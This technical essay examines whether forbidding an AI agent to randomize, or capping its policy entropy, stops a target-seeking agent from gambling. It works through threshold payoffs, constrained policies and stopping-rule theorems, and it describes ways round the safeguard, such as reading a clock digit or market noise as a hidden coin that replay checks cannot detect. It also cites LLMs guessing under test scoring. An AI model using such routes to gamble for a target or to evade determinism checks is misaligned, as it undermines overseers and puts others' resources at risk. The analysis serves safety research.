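# Restricting an agent's randomization to stop it gambling for a target

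## Why a target makes gambling pay

A threshold objective gives a fixed reward if the final total reaches a target and nothing otherwise. Pass marks and sales quotas have roughly this form, as do many goals that people set for software agents, such as finishing the month with at least a certain sum in the account. Mathematicians have long studied threshold objectives in gambling. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) lists the probability of reaching a specified sum among the main criteria for judging a betting strategy. It illustrates the version with a deadline with a debtor whom a loan shark will kill unless the whole debt is repaid in time, so being one dollar short is as bad as having nothing.

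An agent whose goal is to reach a target amount of money will take risks that look absurd to anyone who cares about the money itself. One suggested remedy is to forbid the agent to randomize, or to keep its choices nearly predictable.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same observations. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) writes a deterministic policy as a function $\mu: S \to A$ from states to actions. A stochastic policy is a function $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$ from states to probability distributions over actions, and the agent draws its action from the distribution. That draw is internal randomization, which is chance the agent itself adds when choosing. Other examples are a private coin toss and a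 language model's sampling of its next word from its output distribution. Outside chance is uncertainty in the agent's surroundings, such as market prices or the deal of a card, that its choices or results can depend on. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, wherever the chance comes from. A lottery is self-made if the agent brings it about by its own choices instead of finding it on offer.

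### Forty in hand, a hundred needed

Suppose an agent holds 40. It receives a payoff of 1 if it ends with at least 100 and 0 otherwise, and its total cannot go below 0. If it keeps the 40, its payoff is 0.

The agent can exchange the 40 for a gamble that leaves it with 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This gamble is fair, because the average final total is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the amount the agent gave up. But it raises the agent's average payoff from 0 to 0.4.

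The agent would accept much worse terms. A gamble that leaves it with 100 with probability 0.1 and with nothing otherwise has an average of 10, so entering it throws away 30 on average, and it still pays 0.1 against 0. Below the target any chance of 100 beats no chance, and the 40 has no value to the agent except as a stake. (Whoever owned the 40 may see it differently.)

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer 40 dollars for sure over a half-chance of 100 dollars. Such a system is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a lottery with the same average. Its payoff curve is concave, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. On Forethought's running example, $1 - e^{-0.01w}$ for wealth $w$, the sure 40 is worth 0.330 and the half-chance of 100 is worth 0.316, so the system keeps the 40. An agent whose payoff rises in a straight line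 would take the half-chance, because its average is 50, but would have no reason to prefer the fair gamble, whose average is 40, to the sure 40. The threshold agent prefers both gambles to the sure 40, and the fair one raises its payoff from 0 to 0.4.

Tests of language models can reward gambling in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". Like the 40, "I don't know" is safe but worth nothing. A blind guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right and loses no points if it is wrong, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. When they asked an open-source model for a birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three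 attempts.

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) collects cases from business in which people change how much risk they take through their decisions, without tossing a coin. Executives who can see that they will miss a quarterly earnings target cut maintenance or research, which makes earnings look better now but raises the chance of serious problems later. Portfolio managers adjust the riskiness of their investments over the year because their pay depends on the annual return.

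*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on language models. Six older models, including GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B, played an investment game. Each round, the model could leave safely or take one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The most and the least variable gambles had the same expected loss, so a preference between them was a preference about spread alone. When the prompt told the models to set themselves a profit goal, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, against about 19% without it. The share of choices going to the most variable gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. Both increases are in the direction one would expect if a target makes spread attractive. Telling the models only to maximize their reward made no visible difference to bankruptcy. But the models chose the goals themselves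 and received no fixed payment for reaching them, so the experiment illustrates the effect of a target without testing the payoff in the running example.

### How large the reward for gambling is

The gain of 0.4 is no accident of the particular gamble, and there is a standard way to compute it. Draw the payoff as a curve over the final total: flat at 0 until 100, then a jump to 1. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve lying on or above it. Its height at any point is the best average payoff the agent can obtain with fair gambles from there. Barron and colleagues, who call it the concave closure, write it for a payoff curve $v$ and a holding $x$ as

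$$v^c(x) = \sup\{(1-p)\,v(w) + p\,v(z) \;:\; (1-p)\,w + p\,z = x\}.$$

Some gambles between a lower total $w$ and a higher total $z$ average out to $x$. If the best average payoff among all such gambles is higher than the agent's payoff at $x$, the agent can gamble to earn that higher payoff "in expectation (but no more)".

For the running example, we take $w = 0$ and $z = 100$. The gamble is fair if $p = x/100$, and its expected payoff is then $x/100$. So the envelope is the straight line $x/100$ up to $x = 100$ and flat at 1 after that.

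No fair gamble from 40 can have an average payoff above 0.4, because the payoff is at most $y/100$ at every possible total $y$ from 0 upwards. Below 100 the payoff is 0, and from 100 on it is 1, which is no more than $y/100$. The average payoff of any lottery is therefore at most its average total divided by 100, and a fair gamble from 40 has an average total of 40. To reach 0.4 exactly, the lottery may put weight only on totals where the payoff equals $y/100$, which are 0 and 100. An agent that ends with 60 has failed with 60 left over that could have raised its chance of reaching 100, and one that ends with 150 has 50 more than it needed.

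Investors with this goal behave accordingly. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* treats people who want to maximize the chance that their final wealth reaches a fixed sum, and *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes their best plan as "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". (At a gaming table that takes only limited kinds of bet, the related tactic of staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, goes by the name of bold play.)

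The gap between the envelope and the payoff curve is therefore the reward for gambling, which is what the agent gains by exchanging its present holding for the best fair lottery. With 10 in hand the gap is 0.1, with 40 it is 0.4, and with 99 it is 0.99. The incentive is strongest just short of the target, which is perhaps not where an overseer would look first. An agent with 99 has done nearly everything asked of it, but it will accept a 1% chance of losing everything to gain 1 more.

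The floor at 0 matters a good deal because it limits what the agent can stake. If the total could fall to −100, a fair gamble between −100 and 100 would succeed with probability 0.7. With a floor at −1,000 the probability is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the floor drops. So a deployment in which the agent cannot spend more than it has is much better than one in which it can run up debts that somebody else must settle. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, call the second arrangement limited liability and show that it can make an agent take risks even without a threshold. In their example, an AI assistant has one more answer to give and a user whose satisfaction stands at 10. A moderate answer raises satisfaction by 7 on average and an extremely detailed one by 4.5, since the detailed answer has a 5% chance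 of lowering it by 100. But the assistant ignores any fall below zero, so it counts no loss larger than 10. It therefore values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9, and gives the detailed one. But they also find that when there are more rounds to play, an agent has a reason to be careful, because it must survive to go on collecting rewards.

### Why the same agent looks cautious

An agent with 130 instead of 40 already receives the full payoff of 1, and more money cannot raise it. Any gamble with a chance $p$ of leaving it under 100 lowers its average payoff to $1 - p$, so it will turn down a 99% chance of a million if the remaining 1% means ending with nothing. It is indifferent to gambles that cannot take it below 100. With exactly 100, it refuses every fair gamble, because a lottery that averages 100 and has any spread must sometimes come out lower.

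People have this behaviour in mind when they hope that an agent with a modest target will reach it and stop. The agent does behave this way when it is comfortably ahead, so an overseer who observes it only then will see no other behaviour.

The same rule can make a player gamble while below a target and stop once the target is reached. *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* (2009) considers a player who may toss a coin up to a fixed number of times and whose score is the fraction of heads at the moment of stopping. If the player needs the score to reach some goal and counts anything less as failure, the best plan is to keep tossing while the score is short, up to the last toss if necessary, and to stop as soon as it reaches the goal. This plan is a stopping rule, meaning a rule that determines when to quit a random process using only what has been seen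 so far.

Under the goal-setting prompts, the language models that Lee and colleagues tested raised their own target during play in about half of the games. A threshold agent would have been more prudent and stopped at its target, provided that the target was fixed and the agent could not change it.

### The proposal

If the agent gains by creating a lottery, one possible remedy is to stop it from randomizing its actions. The case for this is strongest when every action has one definite result. A deterministic policy then takes the agent from 40 to a single final total, and its payoff is the value of the payoff curve at that total. The agent could get a mixture of 0 and 100 only by randomizing, so without it the agent can't reach the envelope and gain the extra 0.4.

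A softer version limits policy entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is in a given situation. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, and a coin with a 40% chance of heads has 0.97 bits. Under a cap of 0.1 bits, the less likely of two actions can have a probability of at most about 1.3%. If the agent uses a coin with those odds for a single fair gamble, its chance of going from 40 to 100 falls from 40% to about 1.3%.

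The proposal is attractive in practice because the overseer need not know what the target is, or whether there is one, and need not change what the agent wants. Checking also looks easy, since the overseer can run the agent twice on the same input and compare the results. Engineers already have other reasons to want deterministic policies. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that real applications often require them for reliability, safety and traceability. Their method trains with random noise so that the learner can explore, then switches the noise off for deployment. They were not trying to stop gambling, but if determinism did stop it, the safeguard would require little extra work where people deploy such policies anyway.

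All of this assumes that the lottery comes from the agent's own randomizing and that the rule restricts the right thing. A rule against randomizing could restrict the agent's choice, its access to random devices, or the spread of its results.

A rule about choice requires the same action after the same observations, or nearly so. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes training simulated robots with a penalty of this kind, on the entropy of the action sequence given the states the robot passes through. A policy that stakes its 40 every time it sees a betting table has no entropy by this measure, but it still gambles. Likewise, a language model that answers every question about an unknown birthday with "15 June" is still guessing, even though its answer is perfectly predictable.

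A ban on randomizing has to say which inputs the agent may consult. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a control system for robots, writes a randomizing policy as $a = f(z, \epsilon)$, a deterministic function of the situation $z$ and some random bits $\epsilon$ from outside. On this view, every stochastic policy is a deterministic one with an extra input. Whether an auditor certifies an agent as deterministic therefore depends on whether the auditor counts the random bits among its observations, even though the agent behaves the same either way.

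The spread of results is the probability distribution over final totals, and both the agent's own randomization and chance in its surroundings contribute to it. It is easy to choose a measure that misses one of these sources. To make robots' movements easier for people to anticipate, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, subtract from the reward a term for the entropy of the path through successive states. That entropy includes chance from both sources, but to make learning easier they replace it with a substitute that counts only chance in the surroundings. If the surroundings are fully deterministic, the substitute is zero for every policy, including one that tosses a coin at each step. The two measures are equal for deterministic policies but can differ greatly for policies that randomize.

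The reward for gambling depends only on the spread of results. An agent that swaps a sure 40 for a 0.4 chance of 100 gains 0.4 whether it uses its own coin, consults a device or enters a market. A rule about choice or access therefore reduces that gain only as far as it narrows the spread.

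## Checking whether the agent's own coin matters

Before banning an agent's coin, an overseer should find out whether the agent gains anything from it. The overseer can test this by imagining a deterministic policy in which the random numbers the agent would draw during a run are replaced with fixed values, chosen to serve the agent best on average and used in every run. If the agent is able and allowed to follow this policy, and does at least as well with it as before, then the coin gave it no advantage and banning it will not stop any gambling.

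For a threshold objective the coin is worthless in this sense, provided that the agent can see its running total.

### The proof

Take a policy that randomizes, perhaps at every step. The agent could make all its tosses before it starts, seal the results in envelopes and open one envelope per step, and its behaviour would have exactly the same probabilities as before. But once the envelopes are sealed, each action depends only on what the agent observes. A randomized policy is therefore a single draw from a list of deterministic policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$. The draw has no influence on outside chance, so

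$$P(\text{target reached}) = \sum_i q_i \, P(\text{target reached} \mid \pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i P(\text{target reached} \mid \pi_i).$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best policy on the list does at least as well as drawing one at random. If the random numbers are continuous, the sum becomes an integral and the conclusion is the same.

One step of a proof in *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping* (2022) turns a randomized rule into a deterministic one. The randomized rule stops a process at each moment with some probability. Some fixed values of the noise behind these random choices must give at least the average reward, and the proof subtracts those values from a constant in the rule to make it deterministic.

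The argument does not depend on the shape of the payoff curve. It works for any objective that averages a payoff over outcomes, and somewhat beyond. Henderson, Hobson and Zeng (2018), in *Optimal Stopping and the Sufficiency of Randomized Threshold Strategies*, give the general condition, which is that the value $H$ of a distribution of results is quasi-convex. For any two distributions $F$ and $G$ and any $q$ between 0 and 1,

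$$H(qF + (1-q)G) \;\le\; \text{the larger of } H(F) \text{ and } H(G).$$

A mixture of two options is never worth more than the better one. Expected utility is the standard example, and the probability of reaching a target is an expected utility with a payoff of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.

Stopping an agent from randomizing does not make it cautious. If a table offers the fair gamble from 40 to 100, an agent that plays with probability $q$ reaches the target with probability $0.4q$, which is highest when it always plays ($q = 1$). A careless agent that had been playing half the time could gamble twice as often after being told to stop randomizing.

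The agent doesn't need its own coin for a series of bets either. Suppose it has 40 and plays boldly at a table with fair even-money bets. It stakes 40, which takes it to 80 or 0. At 80 it stakes 20, at 60 it stakes 40, and at 20 it stakes 20. The total eventually hits 0 or 100, and because every bet is fair, it hits 100 with probability 0.4, which is the value of the concave envelope at 40.

### What a private coin cannot do

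Without the table, the agent can either keep its 40 or give away 5 and keep 35. Flipping a coin to choose between these doesn't help, because both totals give the agent a payoff of 0.

A ban on randomizing prevents nothing when every action has one definite result, although this is the setting where it seemed most promising. A coin can only choose among totals that the agent could already reach with certainty. To end with 100 after 40% of its tosses, the agent would need an action that turns 40 into 100, and an agent with such an action would take it every time.

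A gamble needs something that pays out differently depending on the result, such as a casino, a market or a counterparty who has agreed to settle on the agent's toss. In that last case the agent's coin decides the payout, so a cap on the agent's entropy would cut its chance of success. This is probably uncommon, though, because the counterparty has to trust that the agent can't simply pick the winning result.

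### An agent that cannot see its total

The frozen coin is useful only to an agent that can follow the resulting policy, and whether it can depends on what it observes. For example, an agent with 40 might face the same screen twice, with two buttons that each add 30 the first time they are pressed and nothing after that. An agent that sees its total can press left at 40 and right at 70, which guarantees it 100. An agent that sees only the screen and remembers nothing cannot tell the two rounds apart. If it is deterministic, it presses the same button twice and ends with 70. If it tosses a fresh fair coin each time, it has a 0.5 probability of pressing different buttons and reaching 100.

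One of the plans in the sealed envelopes is "left first, then right", which always works. But the forgetful agent cannot carry it out, so the best policy on the list is out of its reach. (A single toss at the start would not help either, since the agent would have to remember the result.)

Researchers who study limits on a running total deal with this by letting the policy see more than the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, show that the best final action can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which may not be clear from the current state, so they add the remaining budget to the state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise lets the policy use a record of the run so far, because its limits apply to the probability of what happens over the whole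 run.

A ban on randomizing hurts the forgetful agent only until it finds a way to keep notes or read its balance. Most agents that handle money can do at least one of these.

### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose action A costs 100 and reaches the target, while action B costs nothing and fails. The agent's average spending may not exceed 50. Always choosing A breaks the limit, so a deterministic agent has to choose B and never succeeds. An agent that chooses A with probability $p$ spends $100p$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$. The limit allows $p$ up to 0.5, so a fair coin raises the agent's success rate from 0 to 0.5.

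The inequality in the proof still holds, since "always A" succeeds more often than flipping the coin does. But the limit allows "always A" as half of a mixture and not on its own.

If the limit applies to every run, the coin again gives the agent no advantage. Any run in which the agent draws A costs 100, so A must have probability zero. Ganguly and Ghosh make the same point about their own model, in which the agent must collect a minimum amount instead of staying under a maximum. When every run has to meet the requirement, each action the agent might draw must be safe by itself, so the agent may as well take the best safe action every time. Mixing a safe action with an unsafe one meets the requirement on average, but if the agent draws the unsafe action, that run will later violate it. In one of their examples, a method that enforces the requirement on every run earns a reward of 0, and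 one that enforces it only on average earns 1/2.

The wording of a budget matters because the agent has a use for its coin only if the limit applies to average spending. An operator who writes "spend at most 50 on average" may have meant "never spend more than 50".

Requirements on probabilities behave like limits on averages, because a probability is an average of ones and zeros. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives an example with two possible runs, where one meets only the first of two goals and the other meets only the second. If each goal must succeed with probability at least 1/2, the agent has to choose between the runs with a fair coin.

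The agent doesn't need much randomness to exploit an average limit. According to *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which builds on earlier work by Altman, some optimal policy has at most as many randomizations as there are limits. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes another form of the solution, in which an agent with $W$ limits can make one draw at the start among $W+1$ deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in a single state. With one limit, the agent tosses one coin to choose between two policies that differ in a single state. An overseer who runs the agent twice in any other state and compares the results will see no sign of the randomization.

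How much such an agent loses when randomization is banned depends on its other options. In the example with A and B it loses everything, because it makes only one decision and has no intermediate option. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measured the loss on a set of test problems in which the agent has a budget and sees only part of its surroundings. The loss was negligible in most of them, and the problems most sensitive to the ban were those in which the agent has to cross a grid in a limited number of moves. Noise in the surroundings can also replace the coin. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that, for one class of models with atomless noise, some deterministic policy is optimal even under average limits.

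### A required average total

Some designers give an agent an average to hit instead of a quantity to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for this. Jobst Heitzig and others on the team developed it because maximizing a badly specified reward can lead to extreme actions. The user states an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the average total. The algorithm can handle several measures, but it is easiest to follow with one measure and a single acceptable value, say 14.

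The algorithm first fixes two reference policies, such as those with the lowest and highest average totals. It then computes the average total each would achieve from every state and after every action. This gives each state and action a range of averages that the agent can still reach.

The agent then picks candidate actions. It picks one freely, and its designers can apply safety criteria to this choice. It picks others whose ranges lie towards the low and high ends. Each candidate receives its own aspiration, as close to 14 as its range allows.

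Next comes the mixing step. The agent computes probabilities that make the candidates' aspirations average to 14, with as much weight as possible on the free candidate, and draws an action. If the free candidate can deliver an average of 14 by itself, it gets all the weight and the agent tosses no coin. If one action can only yield 0 and the other only 28, the second gets probability

$$p = \frac{14 - 0}{28 - 0} = 0.5.$$

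After acting, the agent observes its new state and adjusts its aspiration to keep the same relative position in the new range. Suppose an action with range 0 to 28 leads, with equal chances, to a state with range 0 to 20 or one with range 0 to 36. An aspiration of 14 is halfway up the action's range, so it becomes 10 in the first state and 18 in the second, which average 14. The agent repeats this until the end, and if its model of the environment is correct, its average total is 14.

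That guarantee concerns the average alone. A sure 14 satisfies it, and so does a fair coin between 0 and 28, whose variance is $0.5 \times 14^2 + 0.5 \times 14^2 = 196$. A client who needs 14 of something gets enough every time from the first and half the time from the second. The agent has no reason to prefer the coin, unlike a threshold agent below its target, but no reason to avoid it either unless somebody adds one. (The designers regard some randomness as good for safety, which is a separate matter.)

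Dima and colleagues also prove that the averages an agent can reach are exactly the mixtures of what deterministic policies achieve. Without a coin, the agent can hit only the values that some deterministic policy produces. If those values are 0 and 28 and the aspiration is 14, an agent banned from randomizing misses by 14. The operator could avoid this by asking for an average of at least 14, since the averaging argument shows that if any policy meets that requirement, some deterministic policy does too. But the agent would then deliver 28, and the design was meant to avoid pushing for more.

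### Preferences that are not linear in probability

People often give small probabilities too much weight. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, models this by applying a weighting function to probabilities. It also counts losses more heavily than equal gains. In 2012 Nicholas Barberis used the theory to model a casino visitor who can repeatedly bet one dollar at even odds and must decide when to leave. Under these preferences, choosing randomly between two strategies can be worth more than either strategy alone, so the proof no longer applies.

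Hu (2016), in *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting*, compares three kinds of stopping rule for a visitor who may place up to six bets:

| What the stopping rule may use | Value to the gambler |
|---|---|
| Number of bets so far and current winnings | 0.250440 |
| The whole betting history | 0.250693 |
| Number of bets, current winnings and a coin | 0.250702 |

History helps because the gambler can use it as a coin. If two equally likely sequences of wins and losses lead to the same winnings, the gambler can stop after one and continue after the other, which has the same effect as a fair toss. A real coin helps slightly more because it can have any odds. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* (2016) proves that every rule based on history is equivalent to a randomization over rules that don't depend on history.

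The coin adds only about 0.1% to the value of the simplest rule, and a gambler who can't toss a coin but remembers the betting history still gets about 97% of that gain. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, find a similar result for Barberis's example with five bets. The best randomized plan differs from his in only two situations. In both, the gambler is ahead after four bets, and instead of staying for certain should leave with a probability of 0.9% in one and 3.7% in the other.

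The coin can matter much more when there is only a single bet. Hu and colleagues show that a gambler who would otherwise demand a long series of bets before entering may accept just one if a coin is available. The gambler wants a small chance of winning, which the weighting function will inflate, and normally needs many rounds to create it. Tossing a coin to decide whether to play creates it at once. In this case, a ban on randomizing would keep the gambler out of the casino. In *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, Hu and Zhou (2026) extend the model to bets that lose money on average. Some gamblers still enter, and their best plan may include tossing a coin when their winnings have fallen a moderate distance below their peak.

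None of this helps a pure threshold agent, whose only payoffs are 1 and 0. Weighting turns its probability of success $P$ into $w(P)$, and because $w$ is increasing, the policy with the highest $P$ also has the highest $w(P)$. The coin is useful only when the payoff has more than two levels.

A cautious agent can also benefit from randomizing. Henderson and colleagues consider a decision-maker who judges each plan by the least favourable of several utility functions. If one plan does well by the first function and badly by the second, and another plan does the reverse, randomizing between them gives a middling score on both, which this decision-maker prefers to either plan alone. For objectives based on the tail of a distribution, the need for randomization depends on how the objective is defined. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) shows that deterministic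 rules suffice for a tail average applied step by step, whereas *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that maximizing a tail average of long-run rewards may require one randomized choice.

### Opponents who anticipate the agent

Suppose there are two routes from 40 to 100, and an opponent who knows the agent's policy can block one of them, but only before the agent moves. A deterministic agent always finds its route blocked, while an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin gets through half the time.

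The proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the surroundings stay the same whichever policy the agent follows, and this opponent changes its move in response to the policy. Against an opponent that doesn't adapt, the coin again gives the agent no advantage. If such an opponent blocks the left route 70% of the time, the agent should always go right.

It also matters whether the opponent sees the agent's actual choice before moving. An opponent who does can block that choice whether or not the agent made it at random. Ganguly and Ghosh assume such an adversary, which sees the action and then picks the worst probabilities for the next state. They note that in the standard version of the problem, without a limit on totals, some deterministic policy is optimal. For cases where the opponent cannot see the draw, *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019) gives a modest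 example from network control, where an operator lowers its worst-case risk by randomizing over settings instead of fixing one.

The table lists what a ban on the agent's own coin does in each case.

| Objective | Does the coin help? | Does a ban bite? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, running total visible | No | No; the agent still takes any outside gamble |
| Threshold, no view of the total and no memory | Yes, in place of memory | Yes, until the agent can read or record its total |
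| Threshold, with a spending limit on every run | No | No |
| Threshold, with a spending limit on average | Yes | Yes; from 0.5 to 0 in the example, often far less |
| Exact average total | Only if no deterministic policy hits it | Yes in that case; the agent misses its aspiration |
| Prospect theory | Yes, usually slightly | Barely with many bets, but it can prevent a single one |
| Threshold, against an opponent who knows the policy but not the draw | Yes | Yes; from 0.5 to 0 in the example |

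## Finding the chance already present in the surroundings

An agent that is banned from randomizing can still make its result depend on something uncertain in its surroundings. A threshold agent needs this outside uncertainty with or without the ban, while an agent with an average budget needs it to replace the randomizing it can no longer do.

### Playing until 0 or 100

Suppose an agent at a betting table can make as many even-money bets of 1 as it likes, and it keeps betting until its total is 0 or 100. This policy is deterministic, because the total alone determines whether the agent bets or quits.

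Write $h(x)$ for the probability of finishing at 100 from a total of $x$. The next bet moves the total up or down by 1 with equal chances, so

$$h(x) = \tfrac12 h(x-1) + \tfrac12 h(x+1), \qquad h(0) = 0, \quad h(100) = 1.$$

This rearranges to $h(x+1) - h(x) = h(x) - h(x-1)$, which means that every extra unit adds the same amount to the probability. A hundred equal steps take $h$ from 0 to 1, so $h(x) = x/100$ and $h(40) = 0.4$. (The total can't wander between the two ends for ever, since 99 wins in a row would finish the game from anywhere, and in an endless series of bets such a run comes up sooner or later.)

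Small bets give the agent the same chance as bold play but take longer. Each one adds 1 to the variance of the total, and the final lottery has a variance of $0.4 \times 60^2 + 0.6 \times 40^2 = 2400$, so the agent places 2,400 bets on average. Software may need only minutes to do this. A cap on the size of each bet doesn't lower the agent's chance as long as the bets are fair and time is unlimited.

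### Lotteries with more than two outcomes

A threshold agent wants only the outcomes 0 and 100. Agents with other goals may want more complicated lotteries, which a stopping rule can also produce. *The Skorokhod embedding problem and its offspring* (Obłój, 2004) surveys four decades of work on finding such rules. The mathematician Skorokhod posed and solved the problem in 1961 for Brownian motion, a fair process that moves continuously and unpredictably. Economists often use versions of Brownian motion as an idealized market price.

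Skorokhod showed that a suitable stopping rule can produce any lottery that has finite variance and an average equal to the starting value. The expected waiting time equals the variance.

Skorokhod's rule needed a random draw from outside the process. Dubins soon found one that doesn't. Under his rule, the process first runs until it reaches either the average of the outcomes above the starting value or the average of those below it. The rule then splits the remaining outcomes in the same way, and so on. Each stage is the same as playing until 0 or 100, but with different end points.

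Cox and Obłój's *Classes of Skorokhod Embeddings for the Simple Symmetric Random Walk* discusses an example that works even with bets of 1. Shifted to a starting total of 40, the lottery is 37 with probability 2/9, 40 with probability 4/9 and 42 with probability 1/3. The agent plays until it has 39 or 42, and reaches 42 with probability 1/3. If it has 39, it plays on until it has 37 or 40. It gets back to 40 from there with probability 2/3, so it ends at 40 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The agent never randomizes, but it has to remember whether it has already been at 39, since it plays on at 40 before that and stops there afterwards.

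The agent doesn't need to borrow for any of this. If it follows one of these rules, its total at each moment is the average of the results still possible, so the total can't fall below the worst of them. The condition on waiting time matters because an agent that could wait and borrow without limit would play until it had 100, which a fair process reaches with certainty, and the final average would no longer be 40.

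### When the bets are too coarse

A process that moves in steps of 1 can't produce every fair lottery in this orderly way. Suppose the agent has 40 and wants to end with 39, 40 or 41, each with probability 1/3. If it stops at once, it ends with 40 for certain, so it has to bet. The first bet leaves it with 39 or 41. It can then end with 40 only by betting again, and that bet may take it to 38 or 42, outside the range it wants. Cox and Obłój use this lottery to show that a random walk is more limited than Brownian motion.

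With a coin the problem disappears. He, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Two explicit Skorokhod embeddings for simple symmetric random walk*, give a formula for the coin that the agent should toss at each total $i$. It should stop there with probability

$$r_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i + g_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it wants for ending at $i$ and $g_i$ is the expected number of times it will bet from $i$. In the example, $p_{40} = 1/3$ and $g_{40} = 2/3$, so the agent stops at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise makes a single bet.

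The order of wins and losses can partly replace the coin. To end with 40 with probability 5/16, and otherwise with 38 or 42 equally often, an agent can make two bets and stop if it wins the first and loses the second, which happens with probability 1/4. If it loses the first and wins the second, it makes two more bets and again stops after a win followed by a loss, which adds 1/16. In every other case it keeps betting until it has 38 or 42. But Cox and Obłój note that no rule within this range ends at the starting value with a probability strictly between 1/2 and 1. Once the agent bets, it has a 1/2 chance of two wins or two losses in a row, either of which takes it to an end of the range. The set of lotteries that remain possible is a fractal.

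None of this hurts the agent in the running example, because bets of 1 let it land exactly on 0 or 100. If every bet had to be 30, the agent could reach 100 or get stuck at 10, and its chance of reaching 100 would fall from 0.4 to 1/3, whether or not it had a coin to flip.

### Noise used as a coin

So far the agent has had money at stake in the random process, but it can also watch one in which it has no stake and base its actions on what it sees.

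Cox and Obłój describe a trick of this kind, usually credited to Doob. The agent watches Brownian motion for one unit of time, converts its position into a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, and uses that number to pick a final value from the lottery it wants. Then it waits until the process reaches that value. The expected wait is infinite, and the agent may incur enormous losses along the way, so an agent whose wealth can't fall below 0 can't use the trick with its own money. But it can still read a random number off a price chart, as in the first half of the trick, and act on that number elsewhere.

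The average-budget agent, whose budget allows the expensive action A in half of its runs, needs only one fair bit. If it can see a clock, it can follow the rule "choose A when the last digit is even". Five of the ten digits are even, so over many runs it spends 50 on average and succeeds with probability 0.5, as with the coin. The policy is deterministic, so an overseer who replays a run with the same clock reading will see the same action.

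The rule works if the digit is even in about half of the runs and is independent of how A or B turns out. It would fail if an operator always started the agent on the hour.

A clock can work better than a coin. The forgetful agent in the previous section had to press different buttons on two identical screens, and tossing a fresh coin at each screen gave it a one-half chance of success. If the second screen appears exactly one second after the first, the agent can succeed every time by pressing left when the last digit of the clock's seconds is even and right when it is odd.

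### Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem

The clock trick is a small case of a general theorem. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider an agent that moves through a series of states, where the next state depends by chance on the present state and the action. Each step brings a reward on each of $N$ measures, which might be money spent, tasks completed and so on. A policy $\pi$ then has a vector of expected totals

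$$v^\pi = E^\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \, r(x_t, a_t),$$

where $r(x_t, a_t)$ lists the $N$ rewards at step $t$ and $\beta < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that for every policy, however much it randomizes, some deterministic policy has exactly the same vector. This deterministic policy needs no memory either, since it looks only at the current state and uses the same rule at every step.

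The main assumption is that the process is atomless. No single state may have positive probability, either at the start or after any action. This is less restrictive than it sounds. A state may include a round number such as a total of 40, provided that it also includes something that varies finely, such as an exact temperature or a timestamp with unlimited digits. The theorem also assumes that the probability distribution of the starting state is fixed, that there are finitely many measures, and that the rewards are bounded. (They extend it to some unbounded rewards, and to processes without discounting that stop after a limited expected time.)

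For a single step the theorem is close to an older one about dividing things up. Suppose the agent sees a number $x$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and can either act or do nothing. If it acts, it completes one task and spends $x$. An agent that always tosses a fair coin completes half a task on average and spends 1/4. A deterministic agent has to choose a set of numbers on which it will act. Acting whenever $x$ is below 1/2 completes half a task but spends only 1/8. Acting whenever $x$ is between 1/4 and 3/4 also completes half a task, and spends

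$$\int_{1/4}^{3/4} x \, dx = \tfrac14,$$

so it matches the coin on both measures.

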